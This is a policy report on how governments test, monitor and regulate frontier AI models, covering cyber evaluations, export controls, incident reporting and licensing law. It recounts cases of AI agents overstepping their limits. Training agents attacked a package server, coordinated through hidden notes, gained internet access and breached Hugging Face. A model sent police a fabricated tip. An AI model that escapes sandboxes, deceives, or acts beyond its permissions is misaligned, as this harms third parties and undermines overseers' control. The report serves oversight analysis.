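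GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests. It never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks, which call for much the same help without stating a bad purpose. CAISI did not test a version with the refusals removed, which someone with the weights could create, so its results show only how easy the model is to misuse through ordinary prompts.

CAISI had earlier evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

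Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on July 16 and planned to release its weights by July 27. The British and American centres published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, before the weights came out. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

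The assessment of Kimi K3 gave defenders a few days' warning but didn't stop the release. Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

Woodward and Rogoyski raise two cautions about the Kimi K3 test. Kimi K3's overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone, so it is very uncertain. The testers also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so they weren't comparing Kimi K3 with the products customers get. An attacker may prefer a weaker model that always helps over a stronger one that often refuses, so the practical gap is probably smaller than the scores suggest.

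CAISI belongs to a department that also promotes American technology, so outsiders have a reason to check its findings on Chinese models. AISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and also found it comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks.

### Limits on use and on chips

After testing a foreign model, a government can keep it out of official systems or warn companies about it. In July, *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) relayed an Axios report that officials were considering procurement limits and security warnings to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them.

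Officials have also considered tougher measures. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the administration looked last year at letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department weighed putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would bar Americans from accessing their technology without a licence.

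These measures would protect users of a Chinese model from hidden faults in it, but would do almost nothing to protect the victims of an attacker who uses it, because a criminal can run a downloaded copy without a government contract or a licence.

Chip controls work earlier, by making the next model harder to train. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. Overseas data centres that serve companies in countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must now identify who uses their computers, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Sales of advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence because the chips might be diverted to China. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) adds that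 systems used by online retailers and social media companies are exempt. That could be a large gap, since Alibaba, the developer of Qwen, is an online retailer.

The government has also loosened controls. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 11 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

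A chip shortage slows Chinese developers less than one might expect. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly one-ninetieth of its speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4. Kimi K2.5 came out six months after Grok 4 and scored about the same on Epoch's index. Chip controls may still increase Chinese developers' lag, but they can't affect models that people have already downloaded.

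### US policy since 2024

The US government has mostly not restricted open-weight models. In May 2024 the Commerce Department was considering export limits on closed models only. In Verdict's *Will US export curbs on proprietary AI models be effective?*, GlobalData analyst Josep Bori doubted that this would achieve much while the industry was moving towards open models. In its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks so that the government could act later.

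The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 took the same approach, covering the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule, but The Korea Times reports that the Commerce Department did not formally rescind it until the chip rule of November 2026. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish open models, partly because these could help the United States compete for influence abroad.

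The unpublished White House framework reportedly covers only closed American models. Axios reports that it also expressly rules out any interpretation that would restrict open models after their release.

If those accounts are right, the review doesn't cover open-weight releases, which a developer can't correct once they are out. An American company could publish the weights of a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview without going through the framework. The reported clause would be easier to defend if officials reviewed open models before release, since restricting them afterwards achieves little.

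Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that a voluntary arrangement "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models. That is a fair reason to leave out Chinese models, but it doesn't explain the exemption for American ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed more worried about a few closed American companies dominating the industry than about Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, expected the approach to help Chinese open-source companies.

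### China's proposed limits on its own weights

China may restrict open weights before the United States does. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025) describes a cycle in which Chinese leaders loosen controls on technology when they feel behind and tighten them when they feel strong. Some time after GLM-5.2's release, Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to advanced models. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* noted that Beijing already had the power to limit open releases, so its failure to use that power suggested that security risks had not worried it enough to act.

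On October 16 the ministry proposed export controls on advanced AI. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a developer would need a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten in public evaluations of performance, use or efficiency.

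No released Chinese model was estimated to meet the first test by October 20, but four met the second, including Kimi K3. The draft exempts weights that are already public, which gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules take effect. A temporary requirement to register certain exports began immediately.

Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and cloud services. The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels* describes this as Beijing's preferred business model, which keeps the technology at home and sells access abroad. A source told Reuters that China expected to adopt the rules by the end of the year. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off open models, though it isn't doing so now.

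Strict Chinese controls would change the timelines above. If the best Chinese weights stayed in China, criminals elsewhere would wait longer for an uncontrolled model, so an American delay would protect defenders for longer. But defenders would get no extra protection against Chinese state hackers, who would presumably still have access to the models. Allies would lose some of their insurance against another American shutdown, a risk Woodward and Rogoyski think allies underestimate. Rakuten could keep running the DeepSeek model it already has but might not be able to download the next one.

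## What governments can see after release and inside companies

Unlike a downloaded open-weight model, a closed model leaves a detailed record of its use, but the developer holds that record. The review steps in Executive Order 14409 end when partners receive the model. After that, US officials rely mostly on what companies, victims and journalists tell them.

### The information officials want

Officials who want to follow a model after testing need seven kinds of information, and the developer holds most of it.

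| Information | Who holds it | How officials could check it | Cost in privacy or trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the model | The developer | Repeat the same tests on the public version | Reveals release plans and training methods |
| Failures of safeguards | The developer, outside researchers, sometimes rivals | Reproduce the jailbreak | The report could teach others the jailbreak |
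| Patterns of misuse | The developer; victims and police have other pieces | Read a sample of cases and compare them with victims' reports | Exposes customers' conversations |
| Who has access | The developer, cloud companies and resellers | Compare account lists with contracts and payments | Exposes customers' identities and business deals |
| Security of the weights | The developer and its data centres | Inspect the site or stage a break-in | Creates a description of the defences that a spy would want |
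| Internal deployment | The developer alone | Examine computing records and interview staff | Reveals unreleased products and staff's work |
| AI used to build further AI | The developer alone | Examine code histories and research records | Reveals research methods, often the company's most valuable secrets |

Changes to the model are the easiest to check. A tester can send the public version the same few hundred questions every week and look for a shift in its answers. The developer could also give officials a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the weights file that would change if even one weight did. Officials could then detect a change without holding the weights, but they would still need to confirm that the company was running the fingerprinted file.

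Misuse is harder because the evidence consists of customers' conversations. A company can describe an attack and count the accounts involved without handing over any transcripts, but officials then have to take its word. An outside auditor could read a random sample instead. Suppose that 5% of the sessions a company's filters flag are serious cases that it should have reported but didn't. The chance that a sample of 60 flagged sessions contains at least one of them is:

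1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

If only 0.1% of the flagged sessions were unreported serious cases, the same sample would include one about 6% of the time. Sampling can expose a careless company while intruding on few customers, but it can easily miss a single serious incident. It also can't find anything the filters failed to flag.

Auditors need records from the time of the incident. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 pointed out that an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions, so investigators may not be able to reproduce what it did, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Ordinary network monitoring can also miss a change in a model's behaviour. There is little official guidance on what to record instead. NIST (2026) held three workshops on monitoring AI after deployment and heard repeated calls for such guidance. The agency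 plans to examine how logging should change, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

Companies may share more information if officials can keep it confidential. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* notes that an existing federal programme can protect information voluntarily reported to CISA from disclosure.

### How the Hugging Face attack came to light

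OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13, 2026, but the events leading to the attack began two months earlier. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs them from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. On May 8, an agent in a training run received a task that was impossible because it involved a link to a Google Drive file and the agent had no internet access. The agent attacked Artifactory, a server that supplied software packages to the agents' environment. The attack failed, but the agent discovered that it could save files on the server.

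A few days later, another agent was missing a file and left a note on the server asking whether any other agent had it. More agents found the notes and began to write their own. On May 26, agents got Artifactory to fetch material from the web, which gave them indirect internet access.

Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew about this in late May because an internal team had spotted it. On July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the server and caused an outage. OpenAI deleted the messages, revoked the credentials the agents had taken and patched the flaw they had used. A week later, agents got out through a separate flaw in the same software and broke into Hugging Face.

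Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI discovered on July 20, partly by accident, that its agents had been involved. Its investigators had found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had obtained, and the company asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI published its first account on July 21, according to Geo News' *OpenAI and Hugging Face team up to fix security flaw* (2026).

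A government that relied on the victim would therefore have heard about the attack on July 16 without learning who was responsible, while one that relied on the developer would have waited until at least July 20. Neither would have known about the agents' internet access in May, because no outside company had yet reported any harm. A report in late May would have given officials about six weeks to ask what OpenAI was doing about that access. OpenAI later acknowledged that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

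The company also monitored these agents less closely than it monitors its customers. Metz and Stone write that the models lacked the systems that automatically review and block risky activity. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the safeguards in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. It is unclear how much the government knew at the time. Combs (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI would not comment.

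### The Australian Medicare case

OpenAI took 84 days to report unauthorised access to Australia's Medicare portal, which the government agency Services Australia runs. The access happened on June 18, and OpenAI notified the Australian government on September 10. The 84-day figure appears in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga.

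The article describes two other long delays. A Claude model sent a fabricated tip to Philadelphia police on July 18, and Anthropic didn't detect this for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. Anthropic's 72 days cover only the time it took to notice, while OpenAI's 84 days also include any time the company spent investigating and deciding whom to tell. Better monitoring could help companies notice incidents sooner, but a reporting deadline mainly affects what happens after they notice.

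### What reporting deadlines would have changed

California's SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines for an initial report that range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. Companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

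All these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident. The table shows when a report would have been due if a rule had applied and the developer had learned of the event on the date at the top of the column.

| Rule | Agents reach the internet, May 26 | OpenAI finds its part in the attack, July 20 | Access to the Medicare portal, June 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | May 29 | July 23 | June 21 |
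| EU code, cybersecurity breach, 5 days | May 31 | July 25 | June 23 |
| California, 15 days | June 10 | August 4 | July 3 |

If the clock had started on July 20, none of these deadlines would have led to earlier disclosure of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI published its account the next day. If the clock had started on May 26, even California's slow deadline would have expired a month before the attack. In the Medicare case, 84 days from the access is far beyond every deadline. But if the clock started at discovery, and OpenAI discovered the access only on September 8, its report two days later would have met them all.

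The incidents may not have counted anyway. Most parts of California's definition require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the agents' behaviour in May and July qualified. New York's amended law largely follows California's. The EU code better covers an attack like this one because a serious cybersecurity breach counts even if nobody is hurt. Lawmakers who want earlier warnings should therefore focus more on which events count than on whether companies have three days or 15 to report them.

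There is no equivalent federal duty yet. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours. Its implementing rule was still under White House review on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The rule would place the duty on the victim, who may not know that an AI agent was responsible. A Senate bill mentioned by The Vanguard USA would instead require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

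### The incident practices of October 2026

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published on October 16, covers events that most of these laws would miss. Its broad definition of SI control incidents includes cases where an agent breaches limits without being instructed to, including implicit limits and limits that exist to keep people in control, even if nobody outside the company is harmed.

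The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. An agent that breaks into another company's network causes both. An agent that moves money or operates machinery without permission causes a control incident even if it never breaks into anything.

A near-miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. Of the events at OpenAI in May, the first agent's failed attack on Artifactory looks like at least a near-miss. By May 26, agents had got around the restrictions on internet access and on messaging one another, which fits the definition of a control incident well.

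In its announcement of the guidance, NSA (2026) described control incidents more narrowly, as involving significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A company that read only the announcement might decide that agents leaving notes on an internal server didn't qualify. The guidance's definition is more useful, because officials need to hear about such behaviour before it affects anyone else.

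Companies should make any legally required reports, including those to CISA and law enforcement, before reporting voluntarily to NIST's testing centre and the NSA. National Law Review explains that the voluntary reports should concentrate on what the agent did without permission and why, not only which systems it compromised. Companies should also notify everyone whose systems an agent exploited, even if they weren't its final target. This would include the other organisations that OpenAI identified after the July attack, whose exposed credentials its agents had used. The agencies ask companies to give affected parties timelines and transcripts and, where appropriate, to inform the public as early as feasible.

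To make such reports possible, the guidance asks companies to keep the model's weights, earlier versions saved during training, and logs of its reasoning and actions, including actions the system blocked. It also says that people should verify the key facts, and that any AI models used to cross-check them should come from a different family than the model involved, so they are less likely to have the same faults.

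Near-misses could easily outnumber incidents, and officials might struggle to find the important ones. The agencies left a common scoring system for severity to future work. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a slide presentation from the May workshop, distinguishes continuous information sharing in several directions from formal reports of qualifying incidents to a designated authority. Near-misses probably belong under information sharing, where companies can also learn from one another.

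The TechRadar article criticises the guidance from the victim's perspective. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent behaviour between July and October, while the author counts over 80. About half of the cases reached an outside party. The guidance doesn't address these parties because they were not training or testing agents when the incidents affected them. The author also objects that the guidance leaves out agents that an attacker has tricked. A victim needs the same help whether or not the agent was tricked, though the exclusion makes sense for studying whether agents obey their operators.

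The true number of incidents may be much higher. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. If they are right, companies have failed to detect most of these escapes, and a request to report incidents won't fix that.

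### Models in use before anyone reviews them

Review at release comes late because a model can be useful and dangerous as soon as its developer's staff start using it. Pistillo (2026) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Anthropic made substantial internal use of Claude Opus 4.7 before its release. The model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model with no public version.

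*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) lists dangers that exist even if a model is never released. A spy could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the model could speed up AI research until people could no longer supervise it. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends reports at regular intervals, whenever developers increase the computation behind a model by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list. Her plan is for a hypothetical government-run project, but private companies could report to officials at the same points. The list should include some abilities that are well short of dangerous, so that officials have time to respond.

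President Biden's 2023 order came closest to providing this visibility at the federal level. It required companies to tell the government about plans to train the largest models and to share test results, but not to run particular tests or report particular abilities. California's law now goes further on internal use. It requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models, and to send the state summaries of those assessments, normally every three months.

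The use of AI to build more AI is the hardest internal use to measure. OpenAI aimed to build an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. In its September post *Research acceleration*, it said it had reached the first goal by its own measurements. The share of code that AI writes is easy to count but may reveal little, since a model could write routine code while people make all the important decisions. Officials would learn more from how long agents work without a person checking the result, how much computing power they control, and how often staff overrule them. Competitors would also learn a lot from these figures about how the company does research.

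### Whether the EU AI Act covers internal use

The AI Act doesn't clearly state whether it applies to a model that stays inside the company that built it. Pistillo sets out the arguments on both sides.

The case for coverage begins with Article 2, which applies the Act to companies that put AI systems "into service" in the EU. The Act defines that phrase to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A developer that lets employees in its Paris office use an unreleased system is arguably putting it into service. The Act also applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. The European Commission's guidelines give use in internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market, which suggests that a sale isn't necessary.

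The argument that the Act doesn't cover internal use relies on two exceptions. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, suggests that the duties for models shouldn't apply when a model is used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But the recital also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, and the most capable internal models would probably fall into that group.

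Pistillo thinks these provisions can be reconciled. The Act would not cover training and testing a system before its first internal use. It could apply once staff start using the system, unless the company developed and deployed it only for scientific research.

This reading is sensible and would cover a general-purpose assistant that helps a company's lawyers and programmers. However, it leaves a gap for a model that a company builds only to automate AI research, since the research exception most plausibly applies to that kind of model. Regulators could reply that developing the next commercial product isn't purely scientific research. A company could also keep an internal model away from its European staff and argue that nobody uses it in the EU.

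The dispute matters most for models that never reach the market. If a company releases a model in the EU, its duties to assess and reduce systemic risk cover the model's whole life, including development. Under the Code of Practice, it must also describe how it has used the model, including any use to develop or test other models. But the European authorities might receive that description only after months of internal use.

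### Evaluators inside companies

An outside evaluator embedded in a company could see much of what officials miss. The evaluator could read internal logs, ask staff why they had ignored an alert, and examine a model months before its release. Amodei committed Anthropic to such an arrangement in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it.

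In practice, one person or a small team can see only a limited amount. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, told Congress in October that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models during testing because there is too much data for people to read. An evaluator would therefore see mainly what those systems flagged. The October guidance warns companies against relying on AI alone for this monitoring. Evaluators could plant harmless test incidents in the logs and measure how many the monitors catch.

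Critics also complain that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily on a few small research groups, including METR and Redwood Research, rather than using established security firms. Security firms have more experience tracing intrusions, but the research groups may be better at explaining why an agent attempted one. The Hugging Face attack called for both kinds of analysis, so a mixed team would probably do better than either group alone.

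For the government, the most important detail is what evaluators may report. If their contract requires the company's permission before they speak to officials, their work mainly informs the company. A better contract would list the findings evaluators must report to officials, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission, and bar the company from dismissing them for reporting those findings. It could exclude customers' data and research methods from the reports.

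### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of xAI) signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditing. Officials met the companies on December 3 and set dates for some of the work, according to CNA (2026).

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
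| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor models' alignment and stop them from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance |

These milestones address the right problem, since the Hugging Face attack began with an agent reaching a system in an unexpected way. The dates also let outsiders see whether a company has at least appointed an auditor. But no milestone requires the company or its auditor to report the audit findings to the government. Companies also have only a month between announcing a process and meeting minimum standards, which may be enough to write a policy but is very little time to rebuild the monitoring of thousands of agents.

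Officials would learn much more from the accord if each auditor sent them a short annual statement. It could list which internal models the auditor examined, how many control incidents and near-misses the company recorded, and whether the company had refused access to anything. This would reveal few trade secrets. Microsoft has a testing agreement with the government but isn't among the six signatories, so officials would need another way to get the same information from it.

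### When the danger is a discovery

The agencies' December 2 statement on cryptography dealt with a different kind of disclosure. If a model finds a weakness in an encryption method, withdrawing the model doesn't remove the weakness, and anyone who learns of it may be able to exploit it with ordinary software. Repairs also take longer than for most software flaws, because replacing an encryption method may mean changing every product that uses it. Even after the repair, messages that a spy has already recorded could remain exposed.

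It is hard to decide how much to disclose, because naming the method would let its users start replacing it but would also show attackers where to look. As a compromise, the agencies confirmed the discoveries without naming the affected systems. Officials and the companies repeated at the December 3 meeting that there was no immediate and widespread threat.

Executive Order 14412, which Trump had signed in June, also gave the agencies a ready way to encourage repairs without revealing the weakness. The order aims to speed up the country's move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption methods that should withstand attacks by quantum computers. The December statement urges industry and government to upgrade faster but, as The Paypers notes, gives no timelines or technical requirements. A bank's security team would know that it should hurry, but not which systems to replace first or whether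 the discoveries affected the old methods or the newer ones it was moving to.

Even if the October practices were mandatory, they wouldn't require companies to report a discovery like this. A model that finds a weakness when researchers ask it to look has followed its instructions, so there is no control incident. The companies told the government anyway. A formal rule could require developers to report any discovery that weakens widely used encryption, whether or not they plan to release the model that made it. The rule would need to limit access to the report to a handful of cleared officials.

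Officials have to decide whom to tell next. The administration says it is bringing together AI developers, cloud companies and chip makers. Starting with them makes sense because a few large suppliers can upgrade systems for millions of customers before the details become public, but a small bank that runs its own old equipment would probably be among the last to find out.

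## Voluntary review or legal duty

The companies that told the government about the cryptography discoveries did so voluntarily. Most of the American review process also relies on voluntary cooperation, so its strength depends on what happens when a company refuses.

### Four arrangements and the right to refuse

A government can ask developers to cooperate, as CAISI does in its testing agreements. It can reward cooperation, for example by buying AI only from companies that submit their models for testing. It can pass a law that makes developers disclose risks or undergo audits but leaves the release decision to them. Or it can require developers to get approval before a release.

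| Arrangement | Who can refuse? | What happens then? | Who can appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | The developer | It can release the model untested, though officials may turn to other powers | Nobody, because there is no formal decision |
| Cooperation rewarded through contracts | The developer, if it gives up the contract | It loses government business but can sell to everyone else | A losing bidder or a contractor, through a bid protest or contract claim |
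| Duty to disclose or be audited | Nobody whom the law covers | The developer risks a fine or a court order, but the model can usually stay on sale | The developer, in court |
| Approval before release | The government | The model stays off the market | The developer, if the law provides a hearing or court review |

A voluntary agreement is quick to sign and easy to change, but a careless developer can stay out of it. Government contract requirements have a similar gap, because a company that sells mainly to consumers or gives its model weights away may not care about government business. A legal duty to disclose covers such companies, but a developer could report that its model is dangerous and then release it anyway.

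Requiring approval before release would prevent that, but a slow agency would hold up harmless models along with dangerous ones. Lawmakers can limit the delay by letting a release go ahead if the agency misses its deadline, but an agency with too few testers would then let models through without finishing its reviews.

### Whether voluntary review is licensing in practice

Critics say that the United States already has approval before release under another name. Adam Conner makes this case in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The center, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that the process is voluntary "in name only". Its argument has four steps:

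1. Section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409 says that review must not become mandatory licensing.
2. Developers depend on the government's goodwill.
3. Officials have already intervened in releases.
4. A developer therefore can't really refuse.

In the White House's text of the June order, section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section on model releases "shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Officials therefore can't use that section to justify a licensing system, but the clause doesn't stop them from using another law. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers and provides that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. The Fable 5 order relied on export law, so it didn't breach section 3(c), and Anthropic couldn't have sued under that clause. The Center for American Progress calls the administration's actions "a stark contradiction"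 to the June order, which is a fair political criticism but not a fair legal one.

Developers depend on the government, but it is hard to measure how much. The government is a significant customer for many of them, according to *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a guide by the law firm Fenwick. Officials can also affect a developer's other customers through export controls and supply-chain designations. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms and is still in business, so a company can survive a dispute with the government, but one of the two designations against Anthropic remains in force. The Center for American Progress suggests that OpenAI learned from Anthropic's dispute, since it signed its own Pentagon contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic.

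The evidence that officials have intervened is strong. Two weeks after the Fable 5 order, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limit "bad news" in a public post and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

But both interventions began in June, before officials had finished the voluntary framework. OpenAI's September announcements of GPT-6 Astra describe no government role in choosing the model's testers. Officials may have become less involved, or the framework may have made their involvement routine and less visible. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that it was unclear even who had access to the unpublished framework.

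The claim that developers can't refuse therefore rests mainly on two cases. According to David Sacks, Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable before officials turned to export controls. OpenAI agreed to a limited preview and launched publicly 13 days later. A developer comparing these cases would think hard before refusing a direct request.

Under a licensing system, however, a developer has to wait for permission. Anthropic released Fable 5 without it, and officials then had to find a legal power to stop the release. A licence also gives a company published conditions, usually a right of appeal, and some assurance that approval will last. Anthropic had no such assurance. Government testers had examined Fable's safeguards before the launch, but this didn't protect the company when officials intervened three days later.

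Companies may also cooperate because it benefits them. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, written before the Fable 5 order, argues that leading developers gain from a process they help design because it can strengthen their position and keep smaller competitors out. The article quotes an OpenAI executive who told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations and that no single laboratory should make such decisions alone. The executive said this before the order, so fear of being treated as Anthropic was in June can't explain it.

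The American system is probably best described as an informal veto that officials have used on models with strong hacking abilities. As the administration says, no law makes a developer submit its model for review. But calling review voluntary is misleading once officials have made a specific request to a company they can punish in other ways.

The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might have acted similarly against Anthropic. Its main fear is secret favouritism. In its hypothetical example, officials name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened.

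### Legal limits on approval before release

A president can't set up a licensing system for an industry without legal authority. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Just Security reached the same conclusion about AI and expected courts to immediately block a mandatory permit system if no law supported it.

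Courts protect a single company less well, because a restriction can end before they rule, as the Fable 5 controls did.

Congress could pass a licensing law, but the law would have to comply with the First Amendment, and courts have held that computer code can be speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs on his website. A federal appeals court decided that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

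It is less clear how these cases apply to AI models. Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code or a model's answers, because nobody can learn an idea by reading billions of numbers. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Higher courts haven't settled the question.

The government would have the best chance of defending a rule based on what a model can do, such as one covering models that can break into a company's network without human help. A rule that made release depend on the political opinions in a model's answers would be much harder to defend. The Center for American Progress thinks it is easy to imagine officials secretly imposing such a condition, although it gives no example.

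Calling such a demand voluntary would not necessarily make it constitutional. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors notices about titles it considered objectionable. The distributors were formally free to ignore the notices, but a police officer usually visited to ask how they had responded. The Supreme Court treated this as unconstitutional censorship.

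Approval before release also raises the problem of prior restraint, or stopping speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, set out the safeguards they expect. Within a short, fixed time, the censor must either approve a film or go to court and prove that the law doesn't protect it. The court must then decide promptly.

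A licensing law for models might not need all of these safeguards. Courts have relaxed them for permits that don't depend on a speaker's message, such as permits for events in a park. But a law that included them would be safer from a court challenge. Congress could give the NSA 30 days to test a model, let the release go ahead if the agency doesn't object, and require the agency to persuade a judge if it does. If the evidence were classified, the developer would need lawyers with security clearances to answer it.

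National security doesn't automatically justify a prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. In a case about an AI model, a court would probably also ask whether people could get the same dangerous help elsewhere.

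Disclosure laws are easier to defend, but courts can still block them. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation. Hacking test results are more factual, and a duty to publish them doesn't require a company to take a position on a political controversy.

### Rules already in force

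The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission strong powers over a model after release, but it doesn't require approval beforehand. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and tell a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

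An investigation would normally begin with a request for information, and the Commission can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer. It can also fine a company that breaches its duties, refuses access for testing or ignores a required measure. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must hear the company before fining it, and the company can appeal to the EU's courts.

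China comes closer to requiring approval before release. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. This covers most chatbots. The rules call this process filing, but officials can test the service and ask for changes, and a company normally can't launch until officials accept the filing.

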